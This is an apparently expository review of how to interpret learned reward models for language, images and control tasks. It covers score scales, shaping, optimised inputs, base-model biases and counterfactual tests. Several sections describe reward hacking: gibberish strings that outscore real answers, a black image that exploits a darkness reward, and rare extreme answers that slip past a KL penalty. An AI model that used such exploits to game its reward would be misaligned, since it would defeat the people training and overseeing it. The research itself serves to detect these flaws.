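Christian and colleagues searched for the three-token answers that the small Gemma-based model scored highest and lowest. The highest score they found was 9.4 when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, but only 4.6 when it asked for the worst. This gap could mean that the model gives negative words lower scores even when the question calls for them, but a different C(x) for each prompt would produce the same gap. C(x) also cancels in the difference between the highest and lowest scores for a single prompt. That difference is 22.0 points for "greatest" and 17.1 for "worst", so the two prompts still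 differ once C(x) is removed. This is still weak evidence, since either search may have missed more extreme strings.

In principle, the loss fixes the unit of the scale, because a gap of 2.3 points means odds of ten to one. In practice, the gaps can become inflated, because if the training data never contradict a preference, a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure, in which the predicted probabilities approach 1, and proposes a training objective that limits the gaps. Two networks can therefore rank all answers identically and still have very different spreads, perhaps only because one trained for longer.

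### Shaped rewards in control tasks

For robots and game-playing agents, there is another way to change the scores without changing what the reward favours overall. Potential shaping adds a term to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

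Suppose a task has three states called Start, Middle and Goal, and ends at Goal. From Start, the agent can go straight to Goal or pass through Middle. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at Middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Middle to Goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Start to Goal | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

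The route through Middle earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 with the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 with the shaped reward. The direct route earns 0.5 with either reward, so the best policy is the same. But a search for the highest-scoring single move would return "Middle to Goal" for the original reward and "Start to Middle" for the shaped one, under which "Middle to Goal" scores lowest.

The totals match because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole episode, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy can't affect that. Shaping therefore doesn't change how a search ranks complete episodes from a fixed start. But a search over short fragments may favour those that end where the potential is high, because the potential of the last state stays in the sum.

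Potential shaping leaves the order of policies unchanged, but unlike C(x) it can change the training loss when people compare short clips. People may supply the shaping themselves, since human feedback may already reward progress towards a goal, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. If so, the moment a reward model scores highest could be a step towards the goal rather than the goal itself.

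Jenner and Gleave propose simplifying a reward function before looking at it, by searching for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. "Simple" can mean that most rewards are close to zero, or that the reward changes little from one step to the next. They tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid in which the true reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 everywhere else. When they added shaping to this reward, even with a random potential, the method recovered a reward close to the original.

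Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Reward models trained on artificial comparisons in the same grid still looked very noisy after simplification, though the goal square was often somewhat easier to see. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. The method had left no such noise when it removed the shaping from disguised versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward.

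A strange peak in a control reward may therefore be harmless shaping, and simplifying the reward is one way to check. The check is imperfect because shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two rewards with the same best policy may still produce different policies in practice.

### Ten reward models compared

The fullest set of ordinary scores for language comes from the one-word study by Christian and colleagues, who published the mean, variance and skewness of each model's scores for the "greatest thing ever" question. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail is on the high side. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the published variances.

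| Reward model | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.876 | 0.193 | 0.44 | 0.437 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.274 | 1.017 | 1.01 | 0.071 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.422 | 11.991 | 3.46 | 0.878 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.699 | 5.716 | 2.39 | 1.117 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.613 | 9.558 | 3.09 | 1.133 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.137 | 0.034 | 0.18 | 1.763 |
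| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.239 | 0.781 | 0.88 | 0.504 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B (the "freedom" model) | −6.777 | 2.597 | 1.61 | 1.672 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.031 | below 0.001 | below 0.032 | 1.055 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B (the "LOVE" model) | −5.279 | 1.957 | 1.40 | 1.457 |

The means range from −30.4 to +16.6. Two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model differ by 21 points in their means and by a factor of about 12 in their variances, although they ranked third and fifth on RewardBench. Skewness is positive for all ten models, though only barely for one.

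Measuring a score in standard deviations from the mean removes both the arbitrary zero and the arbitrary unit. On the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.562, so it lies

(4.562 + 5.279) / 1.40 ≈ 7.0

standard deviations above the mean. The lowest-scoring token, at −9.625, is only 3.1 below it. On the small Llama-based model, "freedom" is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean and ".assertFalse" 2.9 below.

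The Gemma-based model's scores have a much longer upper tail than a bell curve, and a shorter lower tail. If the scores were about 256,000 independent draws from a bell curve, we would expect the highest to be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that any reached 7.0 would be about one in four million. Around 240 tokens would score below the model's actual minimum.

The figure of 7.0 is approximate because the published means and variances cover only the tokens that the models' vocabularies share, whereas "LOVE" ranked first in the whole Gemma vocabulary. If the omitted tokens tend to score higher or lower than the shared ones, the true figure is different.

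### What a long upper tail suggests

"LOVE" is one of several tokens that score far above the mean. Even "miracle", the last word on the published list of the Gemma-based model's best tokens, is 6.5 standard deviations above it. A glitch in how the network handles one token would more likely produce a single outlier. So the tail suggests that the model separates a group of suitable words from everything else.

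Christian and colleagues think a long upper tail may be appropriate, because training pushes policies towards high scores, where the reward model has to tell good answers apart. They also suggest the tail could be an unwanted effect of how answers are labelled. Labellers usually pick the better of two answers, not the worse, which may make reward models more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones.

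But a simpler explanation for the tail may be that most tokens are bad answers to the question. Suppose 98% of 256,000 tokens are bad answers with a mean score of 0, the other 2% are good answers with a mean score of 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 0.1, the standard deviation is 1.22 and the skewness is 1.3. The best token would typically score about 8.7, which is 7.0 standard deviations above the overall mean.

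These numbers are close to those of the real model, even though the example contains nothing odd. Among the suitable words alone, the best word is 3.7 standard deviations above average, as we would expect for the highest of 5,120 draws. A long upper tail therefore can't prove either that a model responds unusually strongly to the winning word or that the word is an artefact.

A different reference distribution can reverse the skew. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examined the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores skewed slightly towards high values on 30,000 strings of random tokens, but towards low values on 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, presumably because most of those texts were acceptable and a few were bad.

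The paper mainly examined whether the scores have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If they do, a policy can raise its average reward by very rarely giving an answer with an extremely high score. The policy would hardly diverge from its starting point, so a KL penalty would not prevent this, and the true quality of its answers need not improve. The tests mostly found light tails, although the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

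Such tests can miss inputs that a search would find. Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings for each prompt on their Llama-based reward model, and the best of the eight averaged −2.33. Other strings of the same length score above 40, which a reader could not tell from the random strings' scores.

### Comparing optimised scores with ordinary ones

When a search finds nothing that scores much higher than ordinary text, the reward model may have no large exploits, the search may have been too weak, or the prior may have kept the search close to ordinary inputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* ran a faster variant of GCG on Starling for 1,000 rounds. The best string scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's own text.

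This string would be nearly useless to a policy, because using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. (Calculating this gain from the two scores gives 0.019. The paper gives 0.026, which would fit a baseline of −0.33.) The search can't rule out much higher scores among strings it never tried, since there are, as the paper notes, more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

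Scores far above the ordinary range can come from an exaggerated version of a learned feature, or from the reward model's errors on inputs far from its training data. The ordinary answers may also be a weak baseline, since Zhang and colleagues used one GPT-5 answer per prompt, and the best of several hundred would presumably have scored higher. But this seems very unlikely to close the average gap of 26.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large puts the chance that a person would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish at 1 / (1 + exp(26.3)), or about 4 in a trillion.

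No set of human judgements could support a gap of 26.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons for their summaries. Even if every comparison had pitted the same two kinds of text against each other, with the same winner each time, the data could only have shown an error rate below roughly 1 in 65,000, which corresponds to a gap of about 11 points. Training would also do little to widen the gap beyond that, because the loss is already close to zero. The 26.3-point gap must therefore come from the network extrapolating to inputs far from its data.

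Extrapolation can still get the order right. The same model scored GPT-5's answers 20.9 points above random tokens, which implies an error rate below one in a billion. That is also absurdly confident, but people would surely agree that GPT-5's answers are better. The size of the gap suggests that the model is extrapolating, and human judgement is needed to show whether the order is wrong.

The gap also varies widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. For the story about the girl and her dog, the gap was 13.1 points, which implies an error rate of about 2 in a million. For a question about the worst thing about being a graduate student, the other search found gibberish that beat GPT-5's answer by 7.75 points, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 2,300. A gap of that size would be plausible between a good answer and a terrible one, so it would not have raised much suspicion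 by itself.

Some models inflate all the gaps between their scores, so it helps to compare an optimised score with the model's scores for other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues collected 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used their scores to estimate the 85th percentile as a reference point for training. That percentile would also be a good reference point here, because subtracting it from the optimised score cancels C(x).

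### Comparing repeated searches

Several searches can end at nearly the same score without reaching the highest score the model can give. In the gibberish results for the Llama-based model, search B's eight answers to a prompt scored close together. Search A's did too, with an average minimum of 32.16 and an average maximum of 35.01, but they scored about ten points lower than search B's.

The scores of eight random strings for the same prompt spanned 1.83 points on average, about the same as the 1.76 for search B. Long random strings may score alike because their overall makeup is similar. The eight answers in each search also came from a single trained policy, so their spread shows how consistent that policy is. Training several policies from different starting points would show more about the reward model.

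Inputs with different content can also get similar scores, so the scores alone may not show that two searches found different things. Christian and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" on the Gemma-based model. A search that began with a row of x's reached 9.7 with a string about "authentic Love". Another began with a sentence saying that nothing is objectively best, and reached 9.3 with a garbled version of the same idea.

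Widely spread scores also have several possible causes. Some runs may have got stuck, as probably happened in Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs. If a low-scoring run improves when the search may change two tokens at once, it had been stuck. But a reward model could also have learned several features that produce peaks of different heights, in which case discarding the lower peaks would lose information about those features.

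The runs may not be comparable. C(x) differs between prompts, and a stronger prior usually lowers the highest score a search can reach. Answer length also matters. On the Gemma-based model, the best and worst one-token answers to the "greatest thing ever" question were 14.2 points apart, and the best and worst three-token answers that the searches found were 22.0 points apart. A wider range may therefore only mean that the search could vary more tokens.

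### When the output layer sets the range

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual reward model, which computes its score as a weighted sum of the network's final activations at the last token. This sum has no upper limit. Other designs pass it through a function that caps it, so a narrow range of scores from those models may reflect only that function.

A logistic output turns a raw value of 5 into 0.993 and a raw value of 26.3 into 0.999999999996, so a difference of more than 21 points shrinks to less than 0.007. Repeated searches would therefore appear to reach the same score, just below 1, however much their raw values differed. The gradient is also close to zero near 1, so the searches might stop early. It is better to read the raw value wherever it is available.

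Researchers sometimes flatten high scores on purpose. Wang and colleagues train policies on

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer. Below the reference, u rises almost in step with r, and above it u soon levels off just under zero. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and a penalty weight of 1, training makes the second answer about ten times more likely relative to the first. With u, the factor is only 1.01.

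This reduced reward hacking in their experiments, but it also makes extreme rewards harder to spot. An answer that scores the same as the reference has u = log 0.5, or −0.69, and gibberish that scores 26.3 points higher has a u just below 0. The gibberish still ranks first, but its lead is now only 0.69 points, which doesn't look extreme.

Clipping, which replaces any score beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself, can change what a reward favours. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that researchers often clip the rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1, and warns that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. A search on such a reward would find many inputs tied at the upper limit, even if their scores differed before clipping.

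ArmoRM has the narrowest range of scores among the ten models in the one-word study, with a standard deviation below 0.032. If its scores worked like ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, a word one standard deviation above another would win only about 51% of the time, and most words would be almost tied. But ArmoRM ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench. It is a multi-objective model, which treats different dimensions of human preference separately, so there is no reason to expect its score differences to convert into probabilities in the usual way. Its skewness, which does not depend on the unit, is 1.055, well within the range of the other nine.

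## Whether the content comes from the reward model, the search or the base model

Some of the content in an optimised input can come from the prior, or from the text or image where the search started, rather than from the reward model. Content that does come from the reward model may have been learned before its training on human comparisons, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model.

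### Legible pictures from a generator

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) studied agents that play Atari games from the screen image. For each possible action, such an agent estimates how much reward it will collect from then on. The agent learns these estimates from game scores rather than human judgements, but a search can maximise them just as it can maximise a reward model's predictions.

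Searches that started from random noise often produced fooling examples, which the agent valued highly but which looked nothing like the game. Blurring, smoothness penalties and random shifts, rotations and rescaling did not solve the problem. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that the agents' networks learn features too simple to build up a whole game screen.

They therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's own play and searched over the generator's codes. The results now looked like screens from the game. The agent had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the generator.

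A generator can also lose details that matter. A standard generator mostly leaves out the ball in Pong because it covers so few pixels. The team measured such losses by letting agents play while seeing only the generator's copies of the frames. They also built a fuller version of the generator, which gives extra weight to the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output and penalises copies that change this output.

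| Game | Score with real frames | With copies from a standard generator | With copies from the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14 | −8 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 108 | 95 | 109 |
| Q*bert | 64 | 26 | 31 |

The full version restored the agent's performance in Pong and Atlantis, but in Q*bert the agent still scored less than half of what it scored with real frames. A search through that generator would probably miss some of what the agent responds to.

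### Content that the generator may have added or left out

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for screens on which the agent assigned a high value to a particular action. Many of the results showed very little oxygen, whichever action they had chosen. Surfacing is the only sensible action on such a screen, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen is low. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died by suffocation.

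The flaw was real, but the pictures alone were weak evidence for it. The generator was trained on the play of an agent that kept running out of oxygen, so it may have produced low-oxygen screens in almost any search. Drawing random screens from the generator, without a search, would have shown how common low-oxygen screens were.

Missing content is harder still to interpret. The team trained an agent in a driving simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then searched for scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. The 16 scenes they show include traffic lights and other cars, but in none is the car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians. In a version of the simulator where pedestrians crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

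But if the generator was trained only on careful pedestrians, its training frames contained few or no near-collisions, and it might have left them out even for an agent that rated them as terrible. The generator could produce new scenes, since 73% of the scenes it generated differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. A new arrangement of cars and buildings is still much easier to generate than a kind of event that the training frames don't contain. The team used the generated scenes to decide where to look for the flaw and the second simulator to establish that it existed.

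### How strong the prior should be

Reddy and colleagues apply this kind of search to learned reward models, with an adjustable weight λ on realism. They tested several weights, had a simulated user label the results, and measured how well the final reward model worked. Car racing needed the highest weight and the navigation task the lowest, although they had designed the navigation task so that a low weight should work best.

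An intermediate weight worked best for recognising handwritten digits, a task in which the reward model started with labelled examples of 5 to 9 and was tested only on 0 to 4. The search could produce images of the missing digits because Reddy and colleagues had trained the generator on all ten. With a generator trained only on 5 to 9, the search would probably have had trouble producing a 3, and the reward model's errors on low digits might have gone unnoticed.

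Even setting λ = 0 did not remove the prior from this task, because the search was still over the generator's codes rather than pixels. A generator can therefore still determine much of how a result looks, even when the search is described as "without a penalty".

### A reward that contains no cat

For image reward models, the prior is often a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the usual failure as one in which reward scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), such images typically have oversaturated textures and look much alike.

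*MIRA* compares its own method, which penalises unusual pictures, with an older one that penalises unusual noise. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and a reward model for visual appeal, the older method produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. In an ordinary picture made from this prompt, the fly comes from the prompt and the diffusion model, and optimising for visual appeal does little to preserve it.

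The clearest case uses a reward that the researchers wrote themselves to measure how dark an image is, so what it favours is already known. The older method returned almost completely black images and lost the white cat that the prompt asked for. *MIRA*'s stronger penalty kept the cat.

The black picture describes the reward better than the picture with the cat does, although the cat picture is a better response to the prompt. The reward contains nothing about cats, but someone who saw only the cat picture and did not know the reward might conclude that it is higher for dark scenes with animals in them. They would also miss the exploit, that a black rectangle gets a very high score.

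In *MIRA*'s human comparisons, people preferred its images to the older method's 80.3% of the time, although its images tended to score lower. The stronger prior is the better choice for making good pictures, but researchers who want to know what a reward model has learned also need to test a weaker one, and to treat anything that appears only under the strong prior as something that may come from the generator.

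### Two starting strings

The result of a search over text depends on the text it starts from. Christian and colleagues searched for the answer to "What is the best thing ever?" that the small Gemma-based model would score highest, starting once from a row of x's and once from a statement that nothing is objectively best.

The row of x's turned into a string that praises "authentic Love", calls imperfections beautiful and ends with "Cheers friend!" It scored 9.680. The other search ended with a string that says there is "no universal best thing ever" and closes with "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". It scored 9.336. (Christian and colleagues warn that some printed strings may differ slightly from the tokens found, because of how the paper's typesetting handles spaces and non-Latin characters.)

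Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.344 points means that people would choose the first string about 59% of the time, so the reward model scores the two almost equally. A researcher who had run only the first search might have reported that the model rewards affection, and one who had run only the second might have reported that it rewards caution about sweeping claims. Each string shows something the model scores highly without establishing what it scores highest.

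The second string repeats the message of its starting sentence, perhaps because the reward model scores that message highly or because the search got stuck close to where it began. The starting sentence's score would help to tell which. If it was already near 9, the search had little to improve, but if it was far lower, most of the score came from the changes.

The searches for "What is the worst thing ever?" give some support to the first explanation. The search that started from a row of x's, which has no message, reached a string containing "Never measurable, debated" and scoring 7.523. The search that started from a statement about subjectivity reached 7.672. So at least for this question, the reward model gives high scores to the idea that there is no definite answer, whatever the starting point. The one-word rankings are consistent with this, since "depends" scored well as an answer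 to both questions.

### The same code from opposite starts

The starting string mattered much less when the search looked for low scores. For the "best thing" question, Christian and colleagues started one search from a list of the model's favourite words, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss", and another from a string of x's. The results scored −16.250 and −16.969, and both were jumbles of programming code containing the fragment "invokingState" and rows of angle brackets. Reaching the same content from two unrelated starts is good evidence that the content comes from the reward model, though it doesn't show whether that content affects the scores of normal answers.

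But the content of the lowest-scoring answers changed with their length. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring single tokens were slurs and words for violent crime, whereas the small Llama-based model's were mostly code. When the answer to the same prompt was three tokens long, the lowest-scoring string found for the Gemma-based model was also code. The apparent difference between the two models may therefore come partly from scoring single tokens.

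Length also affected the highest scores. "LOVE" alone scored 4.562 as the greatest thing ever. A short search found a version with "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which scored 9.047. The asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, a common formatting language. The difference of about 4.5 points corresponds to odds of almost 90 to one in favour of the bold version. Another short search found "LIFE" with asterisks and a full stop, which scored 9.445. About half of the bold "LOVE" score depends on punctuation, though a reader would naturally describe these results as being about love and life.

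### Common words score higher

A reward model built on a language model starts with whatever the language model has learned from predicting text. A language model must learn, among other things, how common each word is, which should have little to do with how good an answer is.

Christian and colleagues checked whether common English words get higher rewards. They repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment, because positive words are more common in English. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

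| Question | Without the control | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

They suggest that this comes from the base model and compare it to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. For "best", sentiment seems to explain most of the effect. But the effect may also shrink under the sentiment control partly because there are fewer words to analyse, since the control works only for words with a sentiment rating. For "worst", the effect survives the control and appears in more models than without it.

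This pattern fits leakage from the base model but does not prove it. Labellers may prefer familiar words, and a reward model would then correctly learn that preference from their comparisons. Common words may also be better answers to such broad questions. And common words only tend to rank higher, since "sonder" is very rare but still ranked near the top.

Whether two models shared a base model explained, by itself, about 27% of the variation in how similar their full rankings were. Once the analysis included leaderboard position, sharing a base model had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position. These results hinted that the base model matters, but a better test was needed.

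### The answers that the base models already favour

Llama-based reward models favour agency words, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones favour communion words, such as "friends". To find out why, Christian and colleagues tested the language models themselves in their 2026 follow-up. They measured the probability that small versions of Gemma and Llama give to each of 82 nouns as an answer to the same 54 questions.

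The language models differed in the same way as the reward models. Llama ranked agency words higher for the positive questions, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed for the negative questions. This held for the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the difference was present before both instruction training and reward model training.

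The team also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. If training with some reward could turn Gemma into Llama, that reward would be proportional to log q − log p, where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The trouble is that this formula exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever write. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a hundred million, the difference is 9.2, the highest score on many lists, for a token with no practical importance. The team therefore multiplied by the average of the two probabilities:

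score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005. A token with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 scores 0.3 × (−1.61), or about −0.48, so it stands out as one that Gemma is much more likely to produce than Llama. As a check, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the formula ranked all ten at the top.

In the comparison of small Gemma with small Llama, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for "the greatest thing ever", at 0.504, and "Love" was second from the bottom, at −0.386. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with their size.

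These are almost the same words that topped the one-word rankings of the two small reward models. The lowest-scoring token, at −0.506, was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text. Gemma is much more likely than Llama to start its answer that way, and the searches on the Gemma-based reward model found bold text too. The preference for bold text could also come from the human comparisons, if labellers liked neat formatting. Still, when a search on this reward model returns "LOVE" in bold, the result is close to what Gemma would have written anyway.

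### Training on the same comparisons

Developers of published reward models often use different data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary with each copy.

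When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest in the first saved copies. It narrowed over the first four copies, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The scores for individual words changed as expected if the comparisons were making the models more alike. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

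The team then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data reduced the gap between Gemma and Llama, but the choice of dataset made little difference. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 for their summaries, so a dataset of ordinary size may not be enough.

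Other base models may need more comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 comparisons.

The "LOVE" and "freedom" models, which provide the best-known contrast in the one-word study, also differ strikingly, although their developer trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved its preferences too. These two models were therefore unusually likely to keep their base models' preferences.

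These experiments are the strongest evidence here about where a feature comes from, because only the base model changed. However, the team trained only small models, and it trained small components added to the network while leaving the original weights fixed, so training all the weights might remove the gap sooner. The experiments also measured only one-word answers, so they do not show how much the inherited preference changes the score of a full paragraph.

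### A real feature that no comparison taught

A reward model can pick up a preference that the comparisons never supported. Suppose two base models each pass a single number h to the layer that computes the reward:

- In the model built on base G, h = politeness + 0.5 × communion words.
- In the model built on base L, h = politeness + 0.5 × agency words.

Suppose also that the politer answer usually wins, and that the two answers in every pair contain the same amount of each kind of word. The word terms then cancel whenever training compares two scores, so the two reward models learn the same weight for h, reach the same loss and predict every choice in the data equally well. But adding communion words to an ordinary answer raises its score only under the first model, and adding agency words raises it only under the second.

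Both preferences are learned features, since they affect scores on ordinary inputs. The base models learned them when developers trained them on text, and later training on comparisons did not correct them. A larger set of comparisons would contain more pairs that differ in these words, and each such pair would push the network to separate the words from politeness. That would explain why the gap between Gemma and Llama shrinks as the data grows.

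Even if a search found such a feature reliably, from any starting point and with no prior, it would be a mistake to read the feature as something the labellers wanted. The feature would still affect training. Suppose the starting policy is three times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model has inherited a lead of 1.1 points for "love" from the same base model. Training with β = 1 would then raise the odds to about nine to one. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy would not help much, because that policy already favours "love".

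Agreement between reward models is also weaker evidence when they share a base model. *ReNO* (2024) combines several image reward models in one search, partly because models trained on different preferences should be harder to exploit together. Two of them, PickScore and HPSv2, use the same version of CLIP, an image-and-text network. If a search raises both scores with the same oversaturated colours, both sets of human judgements may favour such colours, or both reward models may have inherited the same quirk from CLIP.

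## Tests that separate learned features from artefacts

Unlike an artefact, a learned feature affects the scores of ordinary inputs. The most direct test is therefore to add the suspected feature to some ordinary inputs, remove it from others that have it, and measure how the scores change. A consistent change in the expected direction suggests that the feature is learned. If the scores hardly change, or if any unusual addition changes them just as much, the pattern is probably an artefact.

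### Hand-made inputs for control tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested reward models for control tasks in this way. They got the idea for one test input, their grid without a goal, from a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the score. For small grids, they made the map from the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to each pixel.

Their reward model received two pictures, one from before each move and one from after it. The programmed reward needs both, because it finds the goal in the first picture and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the learned model responded mainly to the second picture, so it could not be following the programmed rule. They guessed that it was checking whether a goal was visible. The grid without a goal fitted this guess, and they made two more inputs by hand to test it further:

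- With two goals and the agent standing on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1.
- With many goals, the output was a large negative number. The guess had not predicted this, and it suggests that the model subtracts something for each visible goal.

Researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time in Atari games and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest updates its display when the player earns a point, while Breakout updates it one step later, so only in Seaquest could the model predict the reward from the change in digits. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier.

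The display is clearly a learned feature of the Seaquest model, but removing it harmed training less than one might expect. With the display, agents trained on the learned reward scored 712, or 41% of the 1,746 scored by agents trained on the true reward. Without it, they scored 540, or 58% of the true-reward agents' 934.

The size of a change in scores can be a poor guide to how much a policy's behaviour will change. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the scores without affecting behaviour. They also note that swapping the rewards of the two best states may completely change the behaviour, even if the scores barely move.

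### Rewriting text

Researchers have to alter text by rewriting it, because it can't be blurred like an image. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers from a pair according to 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words, then rewrote the answer around them to make the higher-scoring answer worse in that respect or the lower-scoring one better. The paper calls a rewrite a counterfactual if it flipped the reward model's preference, and a semifactual if it didn't. The share of pairs that flip shows how sensitive a model is to an attribute.

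One study compared three small reward models, only one of which had trained on a dataset of comparisons about harmlessness. On that dataset, this model behaved differently from the other two, including by being the most sensitive to harmful content, which is some evidence that the method works. The method also found undesirable behaviour. When an answer declined to help with betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language or false information raised its score.

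The change in score is a better measure of a feature's effect than the flip rate, which also depends on the initial gap between the two scores. A feature worth 0.5 points flips every pair with a gap below 0.5 and none with a larger gap, so the same feature can look important in a dataset of close pairs and irrelevant in one with wider gaps.

*RewardExplainer* applies a stricter version of the test. An explanation passes only if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. The edits can be very small. For example, changing "can" to "should" makes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" more assertive.

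Across three reward models, attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list passed in both directions only 19–23% of the time. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote freely passed 35–38% of the time, and those from language models trained on the results of earlier tests passed 38–48%. Since even the best explanations of ordinary answers failed more often than they passed, a reader's guess about why a strange string scored highly is unlikely to do better.

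The paper also tested whether the gains from retraining on the biases it found came only from the extra data. One model's accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 74.8% after fine-tuning on general comparisons, and to 77.8% after fine-tuning on the same number of targeted ones. The extra data therefore explains only part of the improvement.

A language model that rewrites an answer to remove one feature may also correct the spelling or improve the style. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting the rewrite to put the feature back, then comparing the two rewrites. Suppose an answer with the feature scores 3.0, a rewrite without it scores 3.2, and a second rewrite that restores it scores 3.8. Judging by the original and the first rewrite, the feature seems to lower the score by 0.2. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer because both have had the same polish, and it shows that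 the feature raises the score by 0.6.

Patterns from an unconstrained search can be hard to fit into normal text. A row of angle brackets, for example, will probably lower the score of any recipe, so the test should compare it with another meaningless addition of the same length. A pattern might also work only in combination with others, and adding it alone would then wrongly suggest that it is an artefact.

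### Ordinary inputs with the same pattern

Researchers can also look for the pattern in a large collection of unedited answers. If the reward model scores answers that contain it higher than similar answers that don't, the pattern is probably a learned feature. If there are plenty of examples and they score no higher, it is more likely an artefact. If there are no examples, the test is inconclusive.

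This test needs no rewriting, but a pattern in real answers usually occurs alongside others, which is the problem optimised inputs were meant to solve. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a policy whose biased answers were also better. Several reward models scored the biased answers higher on average, but the paper warns that even an unbiased reward model can do this when bias and quality go together. For one bias, a preference for the keyword "AI", the researchers therefore generated pairs of answers with similar content for 1,000 prompts, with the keyword in only one answer of each pair. One reward model still preferred the answer with "AI" in 96.8% of pairs.

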